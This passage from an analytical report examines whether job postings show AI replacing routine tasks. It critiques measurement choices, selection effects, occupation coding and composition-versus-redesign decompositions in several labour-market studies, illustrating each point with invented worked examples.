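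The researchers sampled 5% of the 188 million US postings that Lightcast collected from January 2021 to June 2025, because running two models on all of them would have taken too much computing. They drew the sample within each combination of occupation, industry and seniority, which gave them about 9.4 million postings. They used the same two models for every year, so differences between years don't come from a change of method.

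Their scores, averaged by occupation, correlated highly with those of Eloundou and colleagues. This is good evidence that the labels are sensible, but it doesn't show whether the changes they found within occupations are accurate. The method also measures exposure, not routineness, and exposed tasks are often not routine. To count routine tasks, a researcher could keep the first stage and, in the second, ask whether each task follows explicit rules.

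The limit of ten tasks could lower the measured routine share even when an employer deletes nothing. If an employer adds four duties to an advertisement that already has ten, the model has to leave four out. If it leaves out routine ones, the routine share falls.

### What to divide by

Researchers who count routine skills or tasks must also decide what to compare the count with. Suppose an advertisement for an accounts clerk lists ten skills, three of them routine, so the routine share is 30%. If the employer then adds ChatGPT and prompt engineering and deletes nothing, three of the 12 skills are routine and the share falls to 25%, although the employer wants as much routine work as before.

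The table shows what happens to three common measures if 1,000 employers post this advertisement and all make the same change.

| Change to the advertisement | Routine share of listed skills | Routine mentions per 1,000 postings | Postings with any routine mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3,000 | 100% |
| Add two AI skills | 25% | 3,000 | 100% |
| Add five general skills, such as teamwork | 20% | 3,000 | 100% |
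| Delete one routine skill | 22% | 2,000 | 100% |
| Delete one routine skill and add two AI skills | 18% | 2,000 | 100% |
| Delete all three routine skills | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The share falls in every case, even in the two where employers still ask for all the routine skills. Mentions per 1,000 postings, the measure that Popa and colleagues tracked over time, fall only when employers delete routine skills. The percentage of postings that mention any routine skill falls only when postings drop their last one, so it misses gradual change.

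The share is especially risky for this report's question because adding AI skills lowers it arithmetically. Postings with more AI skills will therefore tend to have a lower routine share even if AI has had no effect on routine work. Gulati and colleagues, who use shares, control for the total number of skills, but that doesn't remove the problem, because it compares a 12-skill posting that has two AI skills with other 12-skill postings, most of which have 12 ordinary skills and so more room for routine ones. Leaving AI skills out of the total is a better solution, and it keeps the share at 30% in the second row of the table. This exclusion makes no difference in the third row, where employers add general skills.

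### Changes in how employers write

If advertisements get longer because employers add general requirements, the routine share falls for the reason in the table. The other two measures stay level or rise, because longer text has more room for routine phrases. If advertisements get shorter, routine mentions per 1,000 postings fall, but the share may not. Researchers can check for changes in length by reporting both the share and the mentions per 1,000 postings, and by counting only the section on duties.

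Employers also began to write advertisements with language models soon after ChatGPT came out. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 304.3 million job postings with a statistical method that estimates how much of a large set of texts AI has written or modified. By October 2023, when their data on postings end, the estimated share was about 3% to 4% across all LinkedIn postings and roughly 5% to 10% at small firms. At small firms founded after 2015, it reached 10% to 15% for some kinds of job. The method also estimated shares of up to 2% at small firms before ChatGPT existed, so the lower estimates are partly false positives. The share had levelled off by October 2023, though Liang and colleagues note that AI text may have become harder to detect.

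In *More, but Worse*, Wiles and Horton (2024) tested how AI drafts change job advertisements, using 181,962 new employers on an online freelance marketplace in June and July 2023. The platform offered about half of them, chosen at random, a first draft written by a language model, and about 75% of those employers accepted. Among employers who went on to post a job, the offer raised the median length of an advertisement from 56 words to 88. The average stayed at about 100 words because very long advertisements got shorter.

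The number of skills listed per posting barely changed overall, but it rose in design and software jobs and fell in writing and administrative ones. Administrative postings listed an average of 4.8 skills when employers were not offered AI, and about 0.4 fewer when they were. The drafts were also more alike. One employer wanted an Excel database showing how often a search term appeared in a list of business publications. The draft listed Excel, working with large data sets, research skills, attention to detail and time management.

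AI drafts could therefore make routine work appear to decline in office jobs, where researchers expect a real decline. The effect was probably small in 2023. If the reduction came only from employers who accepted a draft, their administrative postings listed about 12% fewer skills. If one in ten administrative postings had been drafted with AI, the average number of skills would have fallen by about 1%. Many more employers may use AI drafts now, and Wiles and Horton don't report whether the missing skills were routine. The drafts also encouraged more employers to post, so part of the difference may come from a change in which employers posted.

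Liang and colleagues found that AI-written text was rare at firms founded before 1980, typically under 5% of the total even among small firms. If routine mentions have fallen as much at those firms as at young ones, AI drafting is unlikely to be the main reason.

Postings also show a false decline in routine tasks if employers increasingly leave out duties they expect applicants to take for granted. Researchers can't rule this out from the postings alone. The best check is to ask workers over several years what they do on the job.

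Employers that mention AI in postings for the sake of image inflate the number of apparent adopters. Their AI mentions don't directly change the number of routine mentions, but they lower the routine share if the total includes AI terms. If such mentions were random, they would weaken any measured link between AI and routine work, but they aren't entirely random. Restaurants that mention AI recruitment tools are advertising jobs with a lot of repetitive manual work, so counting them as adopters could hide a real negative link or even produce a positive one. Researchers can check for this by classifying each mention by its context, as Hosseini and Lichtinger and Indeed did.

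### Which advertisements get into the data

Liang and colleagues point out that large firms may advertise the same position several times a year and rarely update the text. Counting each copy as new demand makes change within an occupation look slower than it is, because old text is repeated. It also shifts the average across occupations towards the kinds of work that employers advertise repeatedly, which could raise or lower the measured rate of routine tasks. Researchers can reduce these distortions by keeping one copy of each advertisement per firm and period.

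Advertisements that never lead to a hire are hard to spot, and AI may have made them more common. In the later version of their experiment, *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (2025), Wiles and Horton report that employers offered an AI-written draft were 19% more likely to post a job but did not fill more jobs. Wiles told MIT Sloan that the tool drew in employers who only wanted to see who was available. If such postings are becoming more common and their text is more generic, they may produce a false decline in specific duties such as data entry. Hosseini and Lichtinger excluded the 1% of firms with the most postings per hire, many of which recruit for other employers. This removes the extreme cases but leaves in ordinary firms that advertise without hiring.

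Lightcast collects postings from more than 220,000 websites, and that set can change over time. The Atlanta Fed cites estimates that 60% to 70% of vacancies appear online, with jobs that need more skills better represented. Routine work will appear to decline if the data come to include more sites for professional jobs, and to grow if small shops and warehouses start to advertise online. Researchers can restrict the data to sites or employers that appear throughout the period, or compare the mix of jobs with official statistics each year.

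Hosseini and Lichtinger compared their data on employees, which come from LinkedIn profiles, with official employment shares. The correlation was between 0.77 and 0.82 for industries but only between 0.37 and 0.41 for occupations, and office and administrative jobs were underrepresented. Neither correlation changed noticeably when ChatGPT arrived. The data therefore represent the mix of occupations poorly, but the distortion is stable, which matters more for a study of change. The same test on job postings would be more useful here.

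### When the text determines the occupation

Studies of change within an occupation rely on a code that identifies each posting's occupation. Companies such as Lightcast assign these codes by computer, using the job title and often other information in the advertisement. If employers rewrite their advertisements, some postings may be assigned to a different occupation.

A change in the tasks of a job can look like a shift of hiring between jobs if software assigns the rewritten postings to a different occupation. Suppose 100 postings for accounts clerks all mention data entry, and employers rewrite 40 of them to replace data entry with analysis of spending. The share that mentions data entry falls from 100% to 60%. But if the software codes the 40 rewritten postings as financial analysts, the remaining 60 clerk postings all mention data entry, so the data show no change within the occupation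 and a 40% fall in clerk vacancies.

Unlike most of the other biases, this one makes a within-occupation decline harder to detect. It also affects methods that separate job redesign from reallocation, such as Wang and colleagues', because some redesign will be counted as reallocation. A change in the coding software could bias the result in either direction, and would probably show up as a sudden jump.

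One check is to follow the same job title at the same firm, whatever occupation code it receives. Another is to recode postings from all years with one fixed program that uses only job titles, although employers can change titles too. Hosseini and Lichtinger regard the codes as imperfect, so they partly avoid the problem by letting each posting match tasks from any occupation.

They also tested for a similar drift in seniority labels, which an algorithm assigns to each job. They checked whether words such as "assistant" and "manager" stayed equally common in the titles of junior and senior jobs, and whether the average experience of the people in those jobs changed. By early 2025, the gap between adopting firms and other firms had changed by only about 0.3 percentage points for senior title words and 0.04 years for senior workers' experience. Researchers could similarly check whether postings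 with "accounts clerk" in the title receive the same occupation code in 2025 as in 2021.

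## Do job postings that ask for AI skills ask for fewer routine tasks?

A growing share of job postings ask for AI skills, and postings that mention AI tend to describe more analytical work than the rest, but this doesn't show that those employers have removed routine tasks. Popa and colleagues looked for a link between AI requirements and fewer routine tasks within job titles but didn't report a test of it. Gulati and colleagues had better data, and their results suggest that employers mostly add AI requirements to jobs that already differed from the others.

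### Growth in AI skill mentions

On SEEK, an Australian job site, advertisements that mention AI skills rose 72.6% in the year to October 2026, while the total number of advertisements fell 6.4%, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK’s new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. AI skills appeared in 2.6% of all advertisements, including 15.5% of those in information and communication technology and 8.9% in marketing and communications. The overall share was still below 2% in March, according to SEEK's monthly report. The growth rate is high partly because few advertisements mentioned AI skills a year earlier. The annual rise is about 11 more advertisements in every thousand.

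Singapore's Skills and Workforce Development Agency analyses more than 300,000 job postings a year. It found that 3.6% mentioned AI skills in 2022, 4% in 2025 and 5.3% in the first quarter of 2026 (Fok, 2026, *Human judgment grows in importance as AI skills demand rises across jobs*). Finance and accounting had some of the largest numbers of AI mentions outside technology, according to AsiaOne's *About 60% of AI-linked job postings in 2025 were for non-tech roles* (2026).

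Lightcast's *Four Takeaways from the 2026 Stanford AI Index* (2026) puts the share of US job postings that ask for AI skills at 2.5%, up 55% in a year and 72% since 2022. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), which uses a broad list of keywords, puts it at nearly 5% at the end of February 2026. Estimates can differ even for the same country and year. For Singapore in 2025, the SWDA found 4%, Lightcast 4.8% and the consulting firm PwC 5.3%. PwC's figure had risen by two percentage points in one year, and the SWDA's by 0.4 points in three years. Lightcast updates its list of AI skills every year, according to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*. Unless Lightcast also recounts earlier years, some of the growth it reports could come from a longer list.

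The AI terms employers use are changing quickly. On SEEK, mentions of agentic AI (software that takes actions by itself) rose 220.7% in a year, compared with 50.5% for generative AI. In Lightcast's US data, agentic skills went from 0.06% of postings in 2024 to 0.23% in 2025. Over the same period, mentions of "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" fell, according to Hatton and Lowney's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs*. A search for those two words alone would therefore show falling demand for AI skills.

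The share of postings that mention AI can also fall within an occupation while it rises overall. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating AI-Driven Skill Change*, analysed about 15.3 million postings from Singapore and the United States, covering 2020 to 2025, and examined seven occupations in finance and manufacturing in detail. In Singapore, the share of postings that asked for AI or machine learning fell after 2022 in several of the seven, including risk managers. Lee and colleagues suggest that employers no longer name AI because it has become part of the software these workers already use. The decline may also be due to their measure, which covers only two skills, "Artificial Intelligence" and "Machine Learning", so an employer that replaced "machine learning" with "Copilot" would add to it.

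If Lee and colleagues' explanation is right, AI mentions will become a worse sign of adoption as the technology spreads, because firms that have used AI for years will look like non-users.

### Can yearly totals show a trade-off?

The figures so far cover only mentions of AI, but Popa and colleagues also counted mentions of routine tasks. They say they used 12 open datasets and one public API (a service from which programs can download data), although they list only 11 datasets and the API. Some of the datasets come from general job boards in the United States, Britain and Southeast Asia. Others cover healthcare or humanitarian work, and five consist of AI, data or business analyst jobs. After removing duplicates, texts in other languages and very short entries, they had 157,552 of the original 230,922 postings.

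The researchers drew up lists of terms for five categories: AI and data skills, routine tasks, soft skills, sector-specific skills and leadership. The first category includes older machine learning and data skills as well as generative AI. A program marked whether each posting contained any term from each category, and the researchers calculated yearly rates per 1,000 postings from 2018 to 2025, which gave five series of eight values each. Because each mark is yes or no, the rate doesn't change if a posting lists one routine term instead of two.

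Popa and colleagues then calculated how closely the five series move together. All the correlations they report are positive, ranging from 0.49 to 1.00, and those between AI skills and the other categories lie between 0.49 and 0.63. Years with more AI mentions therefore tended to have more routine mentions as well, yet they call the two inversely related in their summary of the results. They also describe the trend in routine mentions inconsistently, as "relatively stable" where they present the yearly rates but as steadily declining in the conclusions.

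The positive correlations are not evidence that AI increases routine work either. All five rates dropped in 2021 and most recovered sharply in 2022, and in so short a series one shared dip can affect the correlation more than all the other changes combined. The invented figures below illustrate this effect.

| Postings per 1,000 that mention | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
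|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI skills | 100 | 100 | 100 | 40 | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Routine tasks | 100 | 98 | 96 | 40 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 |

Apart from 2021, AI mentions never fall and routine mentions never rise. The correlation between them is −0.95 without 2021 but +0.53 over all eight years, about the size that Popa and colleagues found. Their claim of a trade-off could therefore be true even though their correlations are positive.

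Popa and colleagues attribute the 2021 dip to scarce data during the pandemic, but scarcity alone shouldn't lower a rate per 1,000 postings. All five categories fell at once, so the postings themselves probably changed. For instance, more of that year's postings may have come from a source with shorter texts.

Even without the dip, eight values would be too few to show much. With eight independent observations and a measured correlation of 0.5, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.9. Yearly values of a series that drifts over time are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater still. The paper's two forecasts have the same weakness. In the smoother one, AI skills decline slightly along with routine tasks, so it doesn't point to a trade-off either.

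Another problem is that the mix of sources changes from year to year. The SimplyHired dataset is from 2019 and the set of business analyst jobs is from 2024, while the humanitarian postings span the whole period. If the datasets of AI jobs make up a larger share of the postings in later years, AI mentions will rise and routine mentions will fall even if no employer changes its advertisements.

Popa and colleagues report no analysis within job titles, and they kept only the text and date of each posting, not the title. Their closest analysis is a breakdown into nine sectors, which they assigned using words such as "nurse" and "developer" in the text. A finance sector may combine accounts clerks with risk managers, so results for the sector can't show whether either job has changed. To test for a link within job titles, they would have needed to keep the titles and compare, for example, accounts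 clerk postings that mention AI with those that don't.

### Postings with and without AI requirements

Gulati and colleagues made such a comparison, but their sample was limited to firms that had advertised at least one job requiring generative AI skills. Even at these 596 firms, only 0.4% of postings (34,584) asked for those skills.

The researchers compared AI postings since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with three other groups. The closest group was postings without AI terms for the same role type, a detailed job category assigned by Lightcast. The sample has almost 60,000 role types and 725 occupations. The second group was other postings in the same occupation, and the third was postings in other occupations. Fixed effects for firms and months removed lasting differences between firms and changes common to all postings in a given month.

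The measure is the percentage of a posting's listed skills that fall into each category. Cognitive skills, such as problem-solving and critical thinking, made up 2.8% of the skills in an average posting. Their share was 1.2 percentage points higher in AI postings, which is 43.7% of that average. If each posting lists 25 skills, that is one extra cognitive skill in every three or four postings. Relative to its average, the share of computer and software skills was 78.8% higher. The share of self-management skills was 44.0% lower, financial skills 30.8% lower and customer service skills 17.1% lower, although the last two differences were not statistically significant in the comparison with other occupations.

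The lower figures for financial and customer service skills are not clear evidence of less routine work, because these categories don't separate the routine work of clerks and call centre staff from other work. The financial category includes the keywords "accounting", "cost" and "budgeting", which an employer might use for a finance director as well as an accounts clerk. "Client" counts as customer service whether the job is in a call centre or a law firm. Each category is also measured as a share of a total, so a large gain in computer skills lowers the other shares.

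Even with a perfect measure of routine tasks, comparing postings that ask for AI skills with those that don't couldn't show that any job had changed. Suppose employers advertise 100 accounts clerk jobs. Eighty are in branch offices and list four routine tasks each. The other 20 are at head offices, where clerks mostly analyse spending, and list one routine task each. The following year, employers post the same 100 advertisements, but add "experience with Copilot" to ten of the head-office ones. Those ten would list one routine task each and the other 90 would average about 3.7, although the tasks in every advertisement had stayed the same.

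The ten AI postings list an average of one routine task, and the other 90 list an average of 3.7. A researcher would find that AI postings contain 73% fewer routine tasks than other postings in the same occupation. But no employer has removed a task, and the average across all 100 postings is 3.4 in both years. The gap comes entirely from selection, because employers added the AI requirement to jobs that already had less routine work.

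### The same kinds of job before and after ChatGPT

Gulati and colleagues identified AI postings only from November 2022 on, so they couldn't compare them with earlier AI postings. To look for change over time, they took the 3,629 role types with at least one AI posting after the launch and followed all postings for those role types, with or without AI terms. Their comparison group was other role types in the same occupation.

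This is a difference-in-differences design. Fixed effects for each combination of firm, occupation and role type removed lasting differences, including any that made analytical jobs more likely to attract AI requirements. If a role type had always asked for more cognitive skills than others, only a change in that gap would affect the estimate. For the three skill categories that changed, the two groups had moved in parallel before the launch, which supports the comparison.

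The table shows both sets of results. The percentages are relative to each category's average share in the sample.

| Skill category | AI postings compared with other postings, after the launch | Change in role types with AI postings, relative to other role types |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | +43.7% | No significant change |
| Computer and software | +78.8% | −8.8% (p = 0.019) |
| Self-management | −44.0% | No significant change |
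| Financial | −30.8% | No significant change |
| Customer service | −17.1% | No significant change |
| Social | No consistent difference | −4.5% (p = 0.005) |
| Project management | No consistent difference | +4.1% (p = 0.056) |

The big differences in the first column do not appear in the second. AI postings ask for far more cognitive skills, but the role types they belong to have not begun asking for noticeably more of them since ChatGPT. The same is true of financial and customer service skills, the categories closest to clerical work. Computer skills moved in the opposite direction from the first column. The simplest explanation is that these jobs were already different before employers began to ask for AI skills.

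The changes in the second column are small, and the one for project management is doubtful. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real change, is 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The researchers tested about nine categories, so the chance of at least one p-value that low would be roughly 40% even if nothing had changed and the tests were independent. The figures for the increase are also inconsistent, since Gulati and colleagues give it as 0.144 percentage points, which is 5.4% of the average for project management, not 4.1%. The decline in social skills is also 0.144 points, so one of the two numbers may be a copying error. The evidence for the change in social skills is much stronger, since its p-value of 0.005 remains significant after a strict correction for nine tests.

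However, a role type can show "no significant change" even if the few postings that mention AI changed a lot. Suppose 5% of a role type's postings mention AI, and that adding the AI requirement raised cognitive skills in those postings by 44%. The average for the role type would rise by only about 2%, which the study might not detect. The results are therefore better evidence that AI has not transformed these role types as a whole than that it has changed nothing in the jobs where employers ask for it.

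The same arithmetic makes it hard to attribute the decline in social skills to AI postings. If 5% of postings mentioned AI, those postings would have to list 90% fewer social skills to lower the average by 4.5%. Postings without AI terms must have changed too. Employers may have introduced AI without mentioning it, or these role types may have changed after 2022 for an unrelated reason. The fall in computer skills is also puzzling, because AI postings list more of these skills and should have raised the average.

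Gulati and colleagues interpret the decline in demand for social skills as a sign that employers expect less collaboration in jobs that use AI. That is possible, but it doesn't show whether routine tasks have declined, because a clerk whose job no longer requires teamwork may enter as many invoices as before.

### Which jobs attract AI requirements

Other data on AI postings also point to selection. Hatton and Lowney report that the 1,000 largest US companies by revenue posted about 30% of the advertisements that mention agentic AI but only 12% of all advertisements. Six of the ten occupations with the most agentic AI postings are technical, and the median salary was $153,000, compared with $125,000 for information technology jobs in general. Most of these employers want people to build AI agents rather than use them. Earlier postings for generative AI skills had a similar profile. In *The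 Generative AI Job Market* (Hatton, Magrini and Milde, 2025), data scientists and machine learning engineers had the most postings, with about 3,000 each. Most of these jobs probably involved little data entry even before ChatGPT.

Postings for middle and senior jobs are also more likely to mention AI skills than postings for junior jobs. In the SWDA's data, the share of middle and senior postings that did so rose from 3.8% in 2022 to 4.4% in 2025, while the share for junior jobs stayed at about 3.4%. Junior jobs probably include more routine work, so a comparison that ignored seniority would show fewer routine tasks in AI postings for that reason alone.

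Selection can also work in the other direction. In Indeed Hiring Lab's sample, nearly half of the driving postings that mentioned AI did so because the company uses it to match trucks with loads. Around 70% of the nursing and medical technician postings that mentioned AI referred to its use in recruitment. Like the restaurant postings described earlier, these add manual and personal work to the AI group.

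The direction may also change as AI spreads. In 2023, employers mainly asked for generative AI skills in technical jobs, but by 2025 some AI mentions in Singapore were for finance and accounting jobs. If more employers start to ask accounts clerks for AI skills, the average AI posting will contain more routine tasks than it did when most were for data scientists. A researcher who tracked only AI postings might then conclude that AI was increasing routine work, even if every clerk's job had become less routine. Hatton and Lowney estimate that existing occupations account for 93% of AI adoption in postings and new AI occupations for the rest, which suggests that this shift could be large.

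Comparing each job with its own past avoids only some of these problems. Suppose a manufacturer moves invoice entry to a service centre abroad in 2023 and keeps only the clerks who investigate discrepancies. A year later, it decides that these clerks could use Copilot and adds it to the job advertisement. A researcher comparing 2022 with 2024 would see AI skills appear and routine tasks disappear in the same job at the same firm. But the manufacturer removed the routine tasks before it asked for AI skills, and it may have asked for them because the job had changed.

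## How much of the change reflects which firms and jobs are being advertised?

When hiring shifts from some employers to others, an occupation's job advertisements can, on average, mention more AI skills and fewer routine tasks.

### Two firms that change nothing

Suppose only two firms advertise for accounts clerks. Firm A, a wholesaler, mentions routine tasks in 50% of its postings and AI skills in 2%. Firm B, a software company, mentions routine tasks in 20% and AI skills in 10%. Firm A posts 60% of the advertisements in 2022, but it loses customers and posts 30% in 2025.

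| | Mention routine tasks | Mention AI skills | Share of postings, 2022 | Share of postings, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 50% | 2% | 60% | 30% |
| Firm B | 20% | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| Whole occupation, 2022 | 38% | 5.2% | | |
| Whole occupation, 2025 | 29% | 7.6% | | |

The share of clerk postings that mention a routine task falls by nine percentage points, and the share that mention AI rises by almost half. The same pattern would appear if employers were replacing routine work with AI, but neither firm has changed the wording of its postings. Studying one occupation at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the shift in postings between employers happens within the occupation.

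### Splitting a change into parts

Now suppose firm A also rewrites some of its advertisements, so that its routine mention rate falls from 50% to 45%. The rate for the whole occupation in 2025 is then 27.5%, which is 10.5 points lower than in 2022. The sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published the standard method for splitting up such a change in 1955. Demographers had long had to deal with the same problem when they compared death rates in populations of different ages. If *w* is a firm's share of postings and *r* its routine mention rate, with 0 for the earlier year and 1 for the later one, her three-part version is

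change = Σ(w₁ − w₀)r₀ + Σw₀(r₁ − r₀) + Σ(w₁ − w₀)(r₁ − r₀)

where Σ means adding up over firms. In the example, the three sums are as follows:

- The composition effect is the change in each firm's share times its old rate. This is −0.3 × 50 = −15 for firm A and 0.3 × 20 = +6 for firm B, or −9 points.
- The within effect is each firm's old share times the change in its rate. This is 0.6 × −5 = −3 points for firm A and zero for firm B.
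- The interaction is the change in share times the change in rate, which is −0.3 × −5 = +1.5 points. It is positive because firm A now posts fewer advertisements, so its rewriting affects fewer of them.

The contribution of rewriting depends on how the interaction is treated. It is 3 points with the 2022 shares, 1.5 with the 2025 shares and 2.25 with the average of the two. Kitagawa used the average in a two-part version of the decomposition, which has no interaction term. The Census Bureau's manual on these methods, *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, also omits the term to make the results easier to interpret.

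The manual distinguishes this kind of calculation from ordinary regression. For example, race may strongly predict who is poor, but a change in racial mix may contribute little to a change in the poverty rate. Similarly, the fact that software companies ask for less routine work can help explain the trend only if their share of postings has changed.

A related method, the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, uses regression and can handle many characteristics at once. The economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a version in 1973, in studies of wage gaps. A researcher fits one regression for each period to estimate how the outcome varies with each characteristic. The explained part is the change that would have occurred if only the characteristics had changed, and the rest is unexplained. In the example, the mix of firms explains 9 points of the fall. The unexplained part, which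 includes the interaction, is 1.5 points.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, show that the two methods give identical results if the outcome is yes or no, every characteristic is a category and the regression is an ordinary linear one. The two-firm example meets these conditions. Most real studies don't, so the two methods can give different results for them.

### Reallocation and redesign in nine million postings

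Wang and colleagues applied both methods to the exposure scores of their 9.4 million US postings. They drew the sample from 25,349 cells, each a combination of occupation, industry and seniority, such as senior bookkeeping clerks in construction. The composition effect measures the reallocation of postings between cells, and the within-cell effect measures the redesign of jobs inside them. They measured both against 2021, the last full year before ChatGPT.

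Average exposure rose until early 2022, mainly because hiring shifted towards more exposed jobs, but from the third quarter of 2023 it was clearly below its 2021 level. From that quarter to June 2025, changes in the mix of firms and jobs advertised accounted for 52% of the change in exposure, changes within cells for 39.5%, and the interaction between the two for 8.5%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used the two-part method and when they included only cells with postings in every quarter.

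Wang and colleagues calculated these percentages by adding up the size of each effect over the eight quarters, ignoring signs, and dividing by the total for all three effects. The results are therefore not shares of the fall in exposure, although the paper sometimes describes them that way. For firms A and B, the same formula gives 67% for composition, 22% for the within effect and 11% for the interaction, even though the interaction made the fall smaller. As shares of the actual fall, the figures are 86%, 29% and −14%.

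Average exposure fell only slightly, from 0.404 before ChatGPT to 0.389 afterwards on the scale from 0 to 1. If every advertisement listed ten equally weighted tasks, a fall of this size would occur if about one in seven advertisements swapped a task that a language model alone could speed up for one that it couldn't.

| Seniority | Postings | Composition | Within cells | Interaction | Exposure before and after ChatGPT |
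|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 655,229 | 60.2% | 18.2% | 21.6% | 0.435, 0.419 |
| Intermediate | 8,135,089 | 47.7% | 45.0% | 7.3% | 0.388, 0.374 |
| Senior | 582,774 | 70.8% | 24.0% | 5.2% | 0.595, 0.571 |
| All | 9,373,092 | 52.0% | 39.5% | 8.5% | 0.404, 0.389 |

Lightcast labels a posting as intermediate unless its wording clearly indicates a junior or senior job. As a result, 87% of postings are intermediate, and they largely determine the overall figures. Redesign appears to matter much less for jobs that employers explicitly advertise as junior or senior. The interaction is large for junior jobs because exposure often fell in cells where junior hiring grew and rose where it shrank, and both patterns lower the average.

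For senior jobs, hiring began to shift away from the more exposed cells in the second quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT did not start the shift.

The timing of the overall fall is also odd. Exposure was 0.002 below its 2021 level in the second quarter of 2023 and 0.018 below in the third. The gap narrowed to 0.006 a year later, then widened to 0.020 in the second quarter of 2025. Wang and colleagues note that business tools such as ChatGPT Enterprise became available around the time of the first drop, though they don't claim these caused it. ChatGPT Enterprise came out at the end of August 2023, a month before the quarter ended, and firms usually take longer than that to reorganise jobs. A change in the websites Lightcast covers, or in how it codes postings, could also produce a sudden drop.

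The Oaxaca–Blinder results also suggest that part of the fall reflects composition. Changes in the observable characteristics of jobs explain 0.010 of the 0.015 fall, and changes in the mix of occupations account for about 90% of that 0.010.

### Interest rates and sectors

Finance, information and professional services, the most exposed sectors, may also be especially sensitive to interest rates, which rose steeply from 2022. A slowdown there would lower average exposure even if AI had no effect. To check this, Wang and colleagues ran the decomposition separately within each broad industry and combined the results using fixed industry weights. The composition effect became somewhat smaller but still turned negative in the third quarter of 2023.

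The within-cell effect hardly changed, but that was almost guaranteed. Every cell belongs to a single industry, so the effect already excluded shifts between industries. The result therefore gives little support to Wang and colleagues' interpretation that shifts between sectors don't explain the redesign.

The check doesn't rule out interest rates as a cause either, because a slowdown in finance may not affect all finance jobs in proportion. If banks stop hiring mortgage processors but keep hiring security guards, exposure falls within finance too.

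### What the cells leave out

Wang and colleagues' cells do not distinguish between employers. If firms A and B were in the same cell, the nine-point fall caused by hiring shifting between them would count as redesign. Employers may therefore have changed their advertisements less than the within-cell effect suggests, or more if hiring shifted the other way. Wang and colleagues leave differences between firms to future work. Their sample has about 40 postings per cell in each half-year, too few to divide by firm.

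Remote work is another characteristic that can vary within a cell. Remote postings had an average exposure of 0.645 before ChatGPT, compared with 0.386 for on-site postings, and the remote share of all postings fell from 6.1% to 5.1%. If a firm stops advertising remote jobs, the cell's average exposure can fall even if the tasks in the firm's other jobs stay the same. This effect is probably small, because a one-percentage-point fall in the remote share would lower average exposure by about 0.003, and part of that would come from shifts between occupations.

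Redesign in this sense is also a change in exposure, not in routine work. Exposure fell most in the most exposed third of occupations. Creative writers, technical writers, web developers and editors have the highest scores in that group, and their jobs probably involved few routine tasks to begin with.

### Why Revelio Labs finds less change within occupations

Revelio Labs, which collects job postings and online professional profiles and supplied the data for Hosseini and Lichtinger's study, made a similar calculation. In *The Tasks You Won't See in Job Postings Anymore* (2025), it reports that the share of listed activities AI could plausibly do fell from 29% in early 2022 to 25.5% in early 2025. Shifts of hiring between occupations account for 84% of the fall, and changes within occupations account for the other 16%, or about half a percentage point.

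Data and document clerks had the largest cut, with their exposed share falling 8.2 points between 2022 and 2024. In the occupations that changed most, the activities that declined included processing financial transactions and reconciling balance sheets, which are close to an accounts clerk's routine work. The other occupations near the top of the list were executives, shift supervisors, aerospace maintenance technicians and technical sales consultants. Few people would expect AI to remove many duties from aerospace technicians, and some of these changes may be due to chance, since a ranking picks out the extremes. Revelio Labs describes the 16% as companies trimming duties from jobs they still fill, but changes in which firms are advertising for an occupation could also contribute.

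Wang and colleagues find more change within cells, at 39.5%, than Revelio Labs finds within occupations. They would be expected to find less, because their cells also divide occupations by industry and seniority. The starting date probably explains much of the gap. Wang and colleagues compare each quarter with 2021, while Revelio Labs starts in early 2022, when exposure in Wang and colleagues' data was at its peak because of the mix of jobs being advertised. The mix shifted back when that hiring boom ended, which added to the composition effect in any comparison starting from the peak.

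Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of Revelio Labs' 16%. Exposure was 0.017 above its 2021 level in the first quarter of 2022 and 0.010 below it in the first quarter of 2025, a fall of 0.027. The within-cell effect was close to zero in early 2022. If it made up 39.5% of the 0.010 gap in 2025, it was about 0.004, or 15% of the fall from the peak. The match may be partly luck, because the within-cell effect grew over time and the two studies define exposure differently. Revelio Labs also divides the change into two parts that add up to 100%, while Wang and colleagues report shares of absolute contributions.

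In the more recent September 2026 edition of the same company's *AI Labor Market Tracker* (Revelio Labs, 2026), 90% of the change in work activities over the previous year occurred within occupations. This figure is not directly comparable with the 16%, because it is a share of all change in the mix of activities, whether or not AI could do them. Revelio Labs' *Lisa Simon on How AI Is Changing Work* (2026) defines this total change as the share of activities that would have to be reshuffled to restore the previous year's mix. Historically it was about 4%, and by mid-2026 it had reached 8%.

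If clerks stop filing paper records and start handing out office supplies, their activities change but their exposure to AI doesn't. The tracker also compares consecutive years, so the mix of occupations has less time to change than in a three-year comparison. This split comes from workers' online profiles, not from job postings. The 90% is therefore compatible with the 16%, and doesn't show that most of the decline in AI-exposed tasks happened within occupations.

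### How adopting firms differ from others

The mix of firms matters most if AI-adopting firms differ from the rest, and adopters are larger on average. They make up only 3.7% of the firms in Hosseini and Lichtinger's data but account for about 16% of employment, so the average adopter is about five times as large as the average non-adopter. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, found a similar pattern in Lightcast postings from September 2023 to November 2025. AI or machine learning skills appeared in 1.6% of postings at all firms but in 2.5% at firms with at least 300 postings.

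Firm size could raise or lower mentions of routine tasks. A large firm may have a specialist who only enters invoices, or it may have automated invoice entry years ago, while a small firm's only clerk handles a mix of tasks. In either case, a shift in hiring towards large firms would change the average clerk advertisement.

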